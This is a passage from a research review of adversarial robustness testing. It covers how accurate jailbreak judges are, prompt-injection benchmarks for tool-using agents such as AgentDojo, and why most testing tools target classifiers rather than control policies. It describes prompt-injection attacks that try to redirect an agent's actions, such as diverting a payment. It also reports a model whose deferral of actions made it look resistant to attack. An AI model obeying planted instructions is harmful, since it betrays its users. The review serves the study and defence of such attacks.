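A judge's mistakes often cancel out in the overall success rate. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. In one set, people labelled 73 of the 330 replies as successful attacks. The judge from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, agreed with 85.5% of these labels, but calling every attack a failure would score 78%. Mu's figures imply that this judge flagged about 85 replies, was wrong about 30 of them, and missed 18 real successes. The resulting attack success rate would be 26%, fairly close to the true 22%, even though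 about a third of the flagged replies were false alarms. These errors matter much more to a developer who wants to use the flagged replies to repair the model than to one who only wants the success rate.

The best judge in the comparison, JADES, splits each request into smaller questions and scores them separately. It reached 92.3% and 95.2% accuracy on the two sets. Its developers also built one of the sets, but JADES came first on the other as well.

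Other judges disagree much more. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tested judges on 596 human-labelled replies. A classifier trained for this task caught 97.4% of the successful attacks, and 83.5% of the replies it flagged were real successes. Three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. For every 100 real successes, the trained classifier would therefore report about 117, and the most lenient chat model about seven.

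If a tester knows a judge's error rates, part of the damage can be undone. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $m$ the share of successes that the judge misses and $f$ the share of failures that it wrongly flags. The reported rate is $q = p(1-m) + (1-p)f$, so

$$p = \frac{q-f}{1-m-f}.$$

The automated judging in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) missed 23.6% of successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, measured against 600 human labels. At those error rates, a reported success rate of 20% would mean a true rate of about 24%. But the judging missed 33% of successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. Assuming the same false-alarm rate in both, a reported 20% would mean about 27% in biology and 21% in cybersecurity, so a single correction for the whole benchmark isn't enough.

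Scanners that inspect software instead of model replies also give conflicting results. *After the Party* (2026) examined three scanners that look for dangerous "skills", or add-on packages for the OpenClaw agent. Of the 61,990 packages that all three had checked, 23,702 (38%) were flagged by at least one scanner and cleared by another. Some disagreement is natural because the scanners inspect different features, but even the most sensitive one found only about 61% of the packages that a reference check had flagged.

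### Agents that call tools

An agent built on a language model calls tools, such as functions that read email or send money, and receives the results as text. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, hoping the agent will obey them.

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests for this in four simulated settings: office software, the messaging service Slack, travel booking and online banking. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 test cases. For example, a user might ask the agent to pay a bill while an attacker tries to make it send money elsewhere.

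A short program written for each task compares the simulated accounts, mailboxes and files before and after the run to check whether the agent did what the user wanted. Another program checks whether the attacker achieved their goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that takes over the agent might also take over the judge.

These tools report three numbers: the share of user tasks solved without an attack, the share of cases solved correctly under attack, and the share in which the attacker succeeds. Testers need all three, because an agent that refuses every request blocks every attack but completes no tasks. In tests of the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, *AutoDojo* (2026) found that a filter for suspicious text cut the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attack from below 10% to zero, but also cut the share of ordinary tasks solved from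 89.5% to 54.4%.

Inaction can look like resistance to attack. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero with its default instructions, but the researchers found in the logs that it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. The test measured little until they told it to act without asking for clarification. The steering network that always goes straight can mislead a test in the same way.

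Checking the final state avoids a judge's errors but introduces others. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that one AgentDojo check required a mailbox to contain exactly one more message than before, so an agent that did the job but also sent a harmless extra message failed. Some planted text had also overwritten data the agent needed. Fixing both kinds of problem raised measured success on user tasks under attack by more than 18%.

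The final state also may not show everything the agent did, such as sending a payment and then reversing it. According to *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), AgentDojo's verdicts are based on the record of tool calls as well as the resulting state. A lane-keeping test similarly needs the whole run, because a car that leaves the road and comes back may finish in the right place.

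Anyone reading a single AgentDojo score should check which version of the benchmark it comes from. The current version has 949 cases, according to *SecOPD* (2026). The whole increase from the earlier version is in office software, which went from 240 cases to 560, so an overall attack success rate now mostly reflects results on office software.

### Harder successors

In 2024 the best models solved fewer than 66% of AgentDojo's tasks even without an attack. DeepSeek-v4-Pro solves 89.5%, which leaves much less room to tell good models apart. The tasks are also short. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counted an average of 3.49 steps per task and found that only six of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan during the run. For the other 91, an agent can plan every tool call from the user's request and ignore anything unexpected. A defence that forces the agent to stick to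 its first plan will therefore look good on AgentDojo.

Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to remove this shortcut. Its 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life take 7.1 steps on average, and all of them need replanning. They also contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first, so an agent can't succeed by ignoring every instruction it reads. The researchers judged none of the nine defences in their main chart acceptable for real use. Some let too many attacks through, and others stopped the agent from doing its work.

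Writing such tests by hand is slow. According to *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), AgentDojo remains the most popular benchmark of its kind, while ordinary agent benchmarks, which measure only how well agents work, are growing much faster. Terminal-Bench, for example, went through two major versions in July and August 2026. MetaPI therefore converts ordinary benchmarks into security tests, reusing their tasks and environments. Gimitest does something similar for control by wrapping an existing simulator instead of building a new one.

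### What agent tests share with control

The equations for a control task fit these agents well. The state $s_t$ is the content of the mailboxes and accounts, the action $a_t$ is a tool call, and the observation is the text that the tool returns. AgentDojo is a closed-loop test because a wrong call at one step changes what the agent reads at the next, and the tester judges the complete run. Its predecessor InjecAgent is closer to an open-loop test because it gives the model one prepared tool result and checks the response.

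AgentDojo doesn't simulate physics. Its environments are Python programs held in a computer's memory, and they change only when the agent calls a tool. A bank account stays the same however long the agent takes to think, whereas a car would keep moving. Errors also don't build up gradually, since a payment goes to either the right account or the wrong one.

| | Chatbot scanner | AgentDojo | Closed-loop lane-keeping test |
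|---|---|---|---|
| Do outputs change later inputs? | Only in multi-turn tests | Yes, through tool calls | Yes, through the car's motion |
| What does the tester judge? | A reply or conversation | A run, mainly by its final state | A whole drive |
| Where does the verdict come from? | Word patterns or a model judge | A program written for each task | A limit on a measured distance |
| Does the world change while the system computes? | No | No | Yes |

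The third row favours control because one rule about distance from the lane centre works on any road, so a search tool can generate thousands of roads and apply the same rule to each. Each new AgentDojo task, however, needs a new check, much as each new photograph needs a new label.

Resetting is easier in software, because the tester only has to restore the data. Zhu and Cai (2026) point out in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that physical systems add uncertain sensing, imprecise movement, wear, and consequences that testers can't always undo. They also warn that a short software command can affect a live bank or hospital. An agent that trades shares would face deadlines and lasting damage, which these test environments leave out. Robots that follow written instructions take the same inputs as a language model but have the problems of a physical system, so they need the simulators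 in the previous section.

### Predictive, generative and agentic AI in the OWASP guides

OWASP, a software-security non-profit whose guidance many security teams use, sorts ten open-source tools into two groups in *AI security testing*. ART, Armory, Foolbox, DeepSec and TextAttack are for predictive AI, which uses input data to predict or classify. PyRIT, garak, Prompt Fuzzer, Guardrail and Promptfoo are for generative AI, which produces text, images or sound.

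A steering network would presumably count as predictive AI, since it turns an image into a number. But the guide's examples of predictive AI are fraud detection, image recognition and recommendations, and the table in each tool's review has rows for classification, object detection and speech recognition but not for control.

These tables are poor evidence of what the tools can do. The table for garak, which tests text systems, has a tick for object detection, and the reviews date from September 2024. The tables more reliably suggest which tasks the reviewers had in mind, because someone chose those same three rows for all ten tools.

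The guide's general advice covers more than its tables do. In its procedure for evasion attacks, testers look for any unintended output with unacceptable consequences, and one example is a regression model that estimates a horse's age from a photograph. A tester could apply the same procedure to a model that outputs a steering angle. However, the example closest to driving is a classifier that might mistake a red balloon on a pavement for a stop sign.

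A separate section covers agentic AI, meaning systems that act over several steps. It recommends reporting how often a failure recurs instead of a single pass or fail, and ranking problems partly by whether the damage can be reversed. Both suggestions would suit tests of automated driving. But the section omits motors, sensors and vehicle dynamics from the four layers it recommends examining, which are the model's reasoning, its tools, the computing infrastructure and messages between agents.

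OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, a separate project, lists 32 tests under applications, models, infrastructure and data. None of the test titles mentions robots, vehicles or physical control, though "Testing for Evasion Attacks" and "Testing for Robustness to New Data" could apply to a control policy's neural network. OWASP's field is software security, so the omission is weak evidence about how many control tools exist. But a security team choosing its tools from OWASP's reviews would not come across Gimitest, Breach or AVFI.

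## Why classification and detection dominate

Lists of security tools leave out existing tools for testing control, so part of the imbalance may come from how people search for tools. It may also arise because control is difficult to test or because demand for such tests is low, but most of the evidence for these causes is indirect.

### Different names for similar work

Engineers who test controllers usually call their work falsification, scenario testing or policy testing, and seldom use the term "adversarial robustness". If naming explains the imbalance, a search using security researchers' terms should miss existing tools for testing controllers.

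This happened with the 28-tool GitHub catalogue, because Owotogbe and colleagues took all their search terms from robustness libraries. Yet control engineers had Breach in 2010 and S-TaLiRo in 2011, years before the catalogue's oldest project, CleverHans, began in 2016. There are more than 20 named tools for control, counting the entrants in this year's falsification competition, the policy fuzzers, the vehicle fault injectors and the reinforcement-learning libraries.

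That number isn't directly comparable with the catalogue's 28, because nobody has checked those tools for licences, documentation and reusability. Counting classification tools just as loosely would add PyTorchFI, NRTK and many others. Still, the number shows that more than a handful of control tools exist.

Naming is only part of the explanation. Falsification tools treat a controller like any other system with inputs and outputs, and neural networks controlled only two of the seven systems in this year's competition. These tools don't flip bits inside a network or poison its training data. An engineer who wants to do either to a policy will find few tools under any search term.

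People who know the vocabulary also find the tools immature. Gross and colleagues, who specialise in testing policies, see "no mature and unified tool support" for the main kinds of policy test. They had a reason to stress this gap because they were introducing a tool to fill it, but random testing beat four of five published policy fuzzers on two of three tasks, which supports their view. Some of the imbalance is therefore real and needs another explanation.

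### Ready-made answers

A labelled test set provides the correct answers before testing begins, and control policies have no close equivalent. If this is the main reason most tools target classification and detection, tools should be common for tasks with recorded answers and rare for other tasks.

ART's growth into other tasks with known answers partly fits that prediction. Fault injection also offers some support, because the TensorFI researchers had to choose angle thresholds for their driving model but not for their ten classifiers.

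This explanation does not account well for regression. Datasets for predicting house prices or steering angles also contain recorded answers, yet ART supports regression only partly. Discrete labels may be the useful property, because a tool can compare them with the model's output without a tolerance.

Policies do have some ready-made measures. Reinforcement learning needs a reward function, which a tester can reuse just as a classifier's tester reuses labels. The return gives each episode a score, but the tester still has to decide which scores count as failures. Gross and colleagues also point out that oracles for policies have very different requirements. Some need only the observations and actions from a test, while others need access to the agent's internal state. A general tool can't have one built-in oracle for all of these, so a more accurate explanation is that policies have too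 many possible oracles.

Language models' free-form replies also lack a ready-made oracle, but by 2024 there were already at least 16 scanners for these models, some with unreliable judges. A missing oracle evidently doesn't prevent people from building tools when interest is high enough. The difficulty of judging a control policy is well documented, but its effect on which tools get built is an inference.

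### The cost of running episodes

Testing a policy usually takes far more computation than testing a classifier. In the exhaustive fault-injection test of ResNet-20, the researchers ran about 172 billion predictions in 37 days, or roughly 54,000 per second. At that rate, they could have run almost a million predictions in the 18 seconds that an average CARLA test took in the fuzzing comparison. This comparison is rough because the networks and hardware were different and an episode contains many predictions.

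If the amount of computation matters, tools for control should concentrate on environments that run quickly, and they largely do. The published demonstrations of Gimitest and RoAd-RL use small games and simple simulations, as do most tests of policy fuzzers. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for a substitute for closed-loop tests because those tests require so much computation.

It is less clear that long test times stop developers from writing tools, because a developer writes the code once and the users run the episodes. A MountainCar test takes only about 0.07 seconds, yet ART has no policy wrapper for that task either. Slow simulations can even be a reason to build a tool, as with ARIsTEO and DriveFI.

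### Missing gradients

Attacks such as FGSM need a gradient, and most simulators don't provide one. To see where this matters, suppose an attacker adds a small change $\delta_t$ to a policy's observation, so that the policy receives $o_t = O(s_t) + \delta_t$. By the chain rule, the effect on the next state is

$$\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial \delta_t} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial a_t}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o_t}.$$

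The factor $\partial \pi / \partial o_t$ measures how the action changes with the observation. An attacker with access to the policy's network can compute it just as for a classifier. The factor $\partial P / \partial a_t$ measures how the car's next state changes with the steering, so the attacker has to get it from the simulator.

Following the effect for one more step requires

$$\frac{\partial s_{t+2}}{\partial s_{t+1}} = \frac{\partial P}{\partial s_{t+1}} + \frac{\partial P}{\partial a_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o_{t+1}}\,\frac{\partial O}{\partial s_{t+1}}.$$

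The last factor describes how the camera image changes as the car moves, so the program that draws the image would need a gradient as well.

An attacker can avoid all of this by using only the policy's gradient. The RoAd-RL library by Mohan and colleagues requires a policy to provide two functions, one that computes its output and one that computes a loss. The library's attacks then need no gradient from the simulator, but they may not lower the return. SA-RL targets the return without gradients from either the simulator or the policy, but it needs many episodes.

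Missing gradients make strong attacks on control policies harder, but they are a poor explanation for why most testing tools target classification and detection instead of control. Fault injectors and fog filters need no gradients, and their developers have also tested them mostly on classifiers and detectors.

### Different interfaces

Image classifiers share a simple interface that takes an image and returns a score for each class. The environments used to test policies vary much more, and Gross and colleagues give this as part of their "primary reason" for the lack of mature policy-testing tools. They also cite the differing requirements of test methods and tasks. This is the most clearly documented explanation, but it is the judgement of one group of developers, who didn't measure the effect.

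They give an example from OpenAI's Gym, a widely used collection of environments, and its successor Gymnasium. Gym normally reports the end of an episode with a single "done" flag, while Gymnasium separates episodes that reach a natural end from those cut short, for instance by a time limit. In Cart Pole, an episode can end because the pole fell or because the policy balanced it for the full time, so an oracle that reads only the old flag can't distinguish a failure from a complete success. Environments with several agents also differ in whether the agents act simultaneously or take turns.

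Gimitest is evidence that these differences are manageable, because it relies on the step and reset functions that most reinforcement-learning environments have. Gym introduced this interface in 2016, the same year that CleverHans began, but Robust Gymnasium did not follow until 2025 and RoAd-RL until 2026. A common interface was therefore not enough to produce mature tools quickly.

The common interface also has no standard way to choose the starting state. Full driving simulators and Simulink models add more differences, so the interface explanation is more convincing for vehicles than for small games.

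### Shared benchmarks

A researcher with a new attack on image classifiers can compare it with earlier attacks on standard datasets and models. If shared benchmarks encourage people to build tools, fields with such benchmarks should have more developed robustness tools.

Mohan and colleagues credit RobustBench, Foolbox and CleverHans with making results in supervised learning easier to reproduce. But they call research on attacks against reinforcement learning "highly fragmented", because most studies use their own code, with different budgets and metrics. Fernández Llorca and colleagues found a similar problem when they considered how to audit self-driving vehicles. An auditor who can't find an attack in a library has to reimplement it from a research paper, which can introduce errors and make a model look more robust than it is. They consider this a greater problem for parts that don't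 use camera images, such as lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

Academic incentives probably strengthen the effect. Owotogbe and colleagues classify 22 of their 28 tools as academic, and 20 tools have an associated research paper. Comparing a new method with earlier results is easier on a widely used dataset, so researchers may have chosen image classification partly for this reason.

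Reinforcement learning has long had shared tasks too, including Atari games and the MuJoCo robots, but their scores normally reward a high return under ordinary conditions, which gives researchers little reason to measure resistance to faults or attacks. Falsification, by contrast, has a competition with common systems and requirements, which attracted eight entrants this year even though the field has no labelled datasets. AgentDojo has played a similar role for language-model agents.

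These examples suggest that good shared benchmarks attract more researchers to a field, but popular fields probably also attract more people to build benchmarks.

### Demand from users

Companies may simply have more classifiers and detectors to test than learned controllers. If this is the reason, testing tools should appear soon after a new kind of model comes into wide use.

When language models arrived, people evidently shifted their attention quickly. PromptBench, LLMart and ASTRA-RL, which all test language models, began in 2023, 2024 and 2025. PromptBench gained 1,386 GitHub stars in its first year, while ART gained at most 843 in any year from 2019 to 2025. But Owotogbe and colleagues caution that stars measure public interest rather than how many companies use a tool.

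The available findings on practitioners are indirect and much weaker evidence than a survey of which models companies deploy and which tools they use would be. Fernández Llorca and colleagues cite earlier research in which many practitioners treated adversarial examples more as a performance problem than a security problem. Ordinary software vulnerabilities also seemed more common in practice. These findings make it doubtful that industrial demand produced so many attack libraries, especially since most of the catalogued tools came from universities.

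Developers of automated vehicles want control tests, since respondents to the survey in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* already use them. Demand for classifier tests is plausibly greater than demand for control tests across the whole economy, but this is still an inference.

### The case for testing perception first

The imbalance could also be partly a sensible choice. In many automated vehicles, a learned detector finds pedestrians and a conventional controller steers and brakes. Fernández Llorca and colleagues judge that AI has a smaller role in control than in perception or planning. If engineers already understand the controller well, testing the detector first is a good use of their time.

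Perception is also easier for an outsider to reach, since anyone can put a sticker on a road sign. The researchers say they focused their review on cameras, lidar and classification partly because of this exposure and partly because more published work was available. Their selection of evasion attacks on vehicles includes five research demonstrations: three on perception, one on a planner and one on a network that steers from camera images. Only one of the five, which altered traffic signs, had been tried on a vehicle or similar testbed.

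A good detector score leaves much unknown about how the vehicle will behave. Suppose a detector misses pedestrians in 5% of frames, and the car's software stops tracking a pedestrian after five misses in a row. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing a pedestrian in all five frames is $0.05^5$, or about three in ten million. If the detector instead misses the same 5% of pedestrians in every frame, perhaps because of their clothing, the chance is 5%. Both detectors would find 95% of pedestrians in a set of photographs if each pedestrian appeared in the same number of frames.

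Fernández Llorca and colleagues likewise warn that auditing components separately may give a poor estimate of the whole system's vulnerabilities. In their account, testers can examine each model separately and then test larger and larger combinations, or start with the whole system and investigate components only when it fails.

The argument for testing perception first also weakens as networks take over more of the driving. The researchers describe end-to-end learning as increasingly dominant in planning, and a network that plans a path directly from images may have no separate detector to test. The argument also mainly explains tools for vehicles. IBM's developers built ART for visual recognition in general, so road safety is unlikely to have determined its early design.

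### Law and standards

Legal requirements could create demand for particular tests. The most relevant general law in Europe is the AI Act, and the European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out its robustness requirements for high-risk systems. Providers must protect these systems, where appropriate, against poisoned data, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples. ART users will recognize these categories, but the article doesn't mention classification, detection or control.

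Some of the article's wording suits control well, such as the requirement that high-risk systems be as resilient as possible to faults "within the system or the environment in which the system operates". Other parts fit a classifier more easily, such as the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The article mentions feedback loops only for systems that continue to learn after sale and might learn from their own biased outputs. That differs from the loop in a car, where steering changes the next camera image.

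Experts may still read this general wording with classifiers in mind. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal analysis of Article 15, illustrates robustness with research on computer vision and language.

The Act can't be the original cause of the imbalance, because the Commission proposed it in April 2021, after at least 14 of the 28 catalogued tools had begun and after releases of new tools had peaked in 2019. Its requirements for high-risk systems still don't apply, because an amendment postponed them shortly before the original deadline of 2 August 2026. Garrigues, a law firm, dates the amendment's publication to 24 July. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

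Fernández Llorca and colleagues, working from the 2021 proposal, explain that detailed requirements for automated driving come through separate acts under vehicle law. The 2026 amendment has special provisions for machinery, which includes robots, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026).

Vehicle law already requires tests of control. UN Regulation 157, for example, covers automated lane keeping. Manufacturers and regulators therefore have a legal reason to run closed-loop tests, but they can do so without a Python attack library, using moving dummies and driving robots on test tracks that can measure a car's position to within a centimetre.

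Technical standards may have more influence in future. If a provider follows a harmonised European standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 only one such standard for the AI Act, on quality management, was available.

Standards for computer vision are further along. Public consultation on CEN's *prEN 18281* (2026), a draft European standard for evaluating vision systems, ended in May. Consultation on CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026), which covers cybersecurity and closely follows Article 15's list of attacks, ended in July. The project for a dedicated robustness standard began only on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project notice from the German standards body. If vision providers get clear instructions years before developers of learned controllers,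 the standards could reinforce the imbalance.

The wider list of standards also covers classification and related tasks more than control. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, includes standards or drafts for vision, language, classification, regression, clustering and recommendation. None of the listed titles mentions control or reinforcement learning. But the sheet lists only some of the 145 standards that two committees have published or are developing, and it includes a series on functional safety, which could well be relevant to controllers.

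The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. ISO (2021) gives an overview of assessment methods, and ISO (2023) covers formal methods, which prove that a network has a certain property. A third part, on statistical methods, was still a draft in mid-2026, although voting on it had closed. In it, ISO presents these methods as a way to explore a wide range of a network's possible inputs. The series applies to a steering network as much as to a sign classifier, but the steering network would still need a closed-loop test.

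ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, addresses AI safety in road vehicles. It comes from ISO's road-vehicle committee, while ISO/IEC 24029 comes from the joint committee on artificial intelligence. The standards are thus divided between communities just as the tools are, and someone who follows only the AI committee could easily miss the vehicle work.

### Which explanations have the best evidence

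The naming explanation ranks first because the search terms are public and anyone can check which tools they missed. It explains well why the catalogue lacks control tools, but not why the existing ones are immature. Shared benchmarks and different interfaces are the best-supported explanations for that. Benchmarks rank slightly higher because the same pattern appears in falsification and language-model testing, whereas reinforcement learning had a common interface for years before the tools arrived.

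| Rank | Explanation | Basis | Evidence that could change its rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different names and communities | Documented for the catalogue | A new search using control engineers' terms and including Matlab projects |
| 2 | Shared benchmarks | Documented difference, inferred cause | Whether a popular robustness benchmark for policies leads to more tools |
| 3 | Different interfaces | Stated by tool developers, but not measured | The time needed to connect one tool to several simulators |
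| 4 | Ready-made answers | Documented difficulty, inferred cause | A count of tools for regression, which has recorded answers but no discrete labels |
| 5 | Cost of episodes | Documented cost, inferred effect on developers | Whether tools multiply when simulators become faster |
| 6 | Greater demand | Mostly inferred | A survey of the models companies deploy and the tools they use |
| 7 | Missing gradients | Inferred, and a poor fit for tools that need no gradients | Whether simulators with gradients attract many more tools |
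| 8 | Law and standards | Ruled out by the dates as the original cause | New tools after the high-risk rules take effect |

The order of the middle ranks is uncertain because these causes can reinforce one another. For example, an expensive simulator with an unusual interface is a poor basis for a shared benchmark. The argument for testing perception first is unranked because it is mainly about what engineers should do, and it applies only to systems with a separate perception component.
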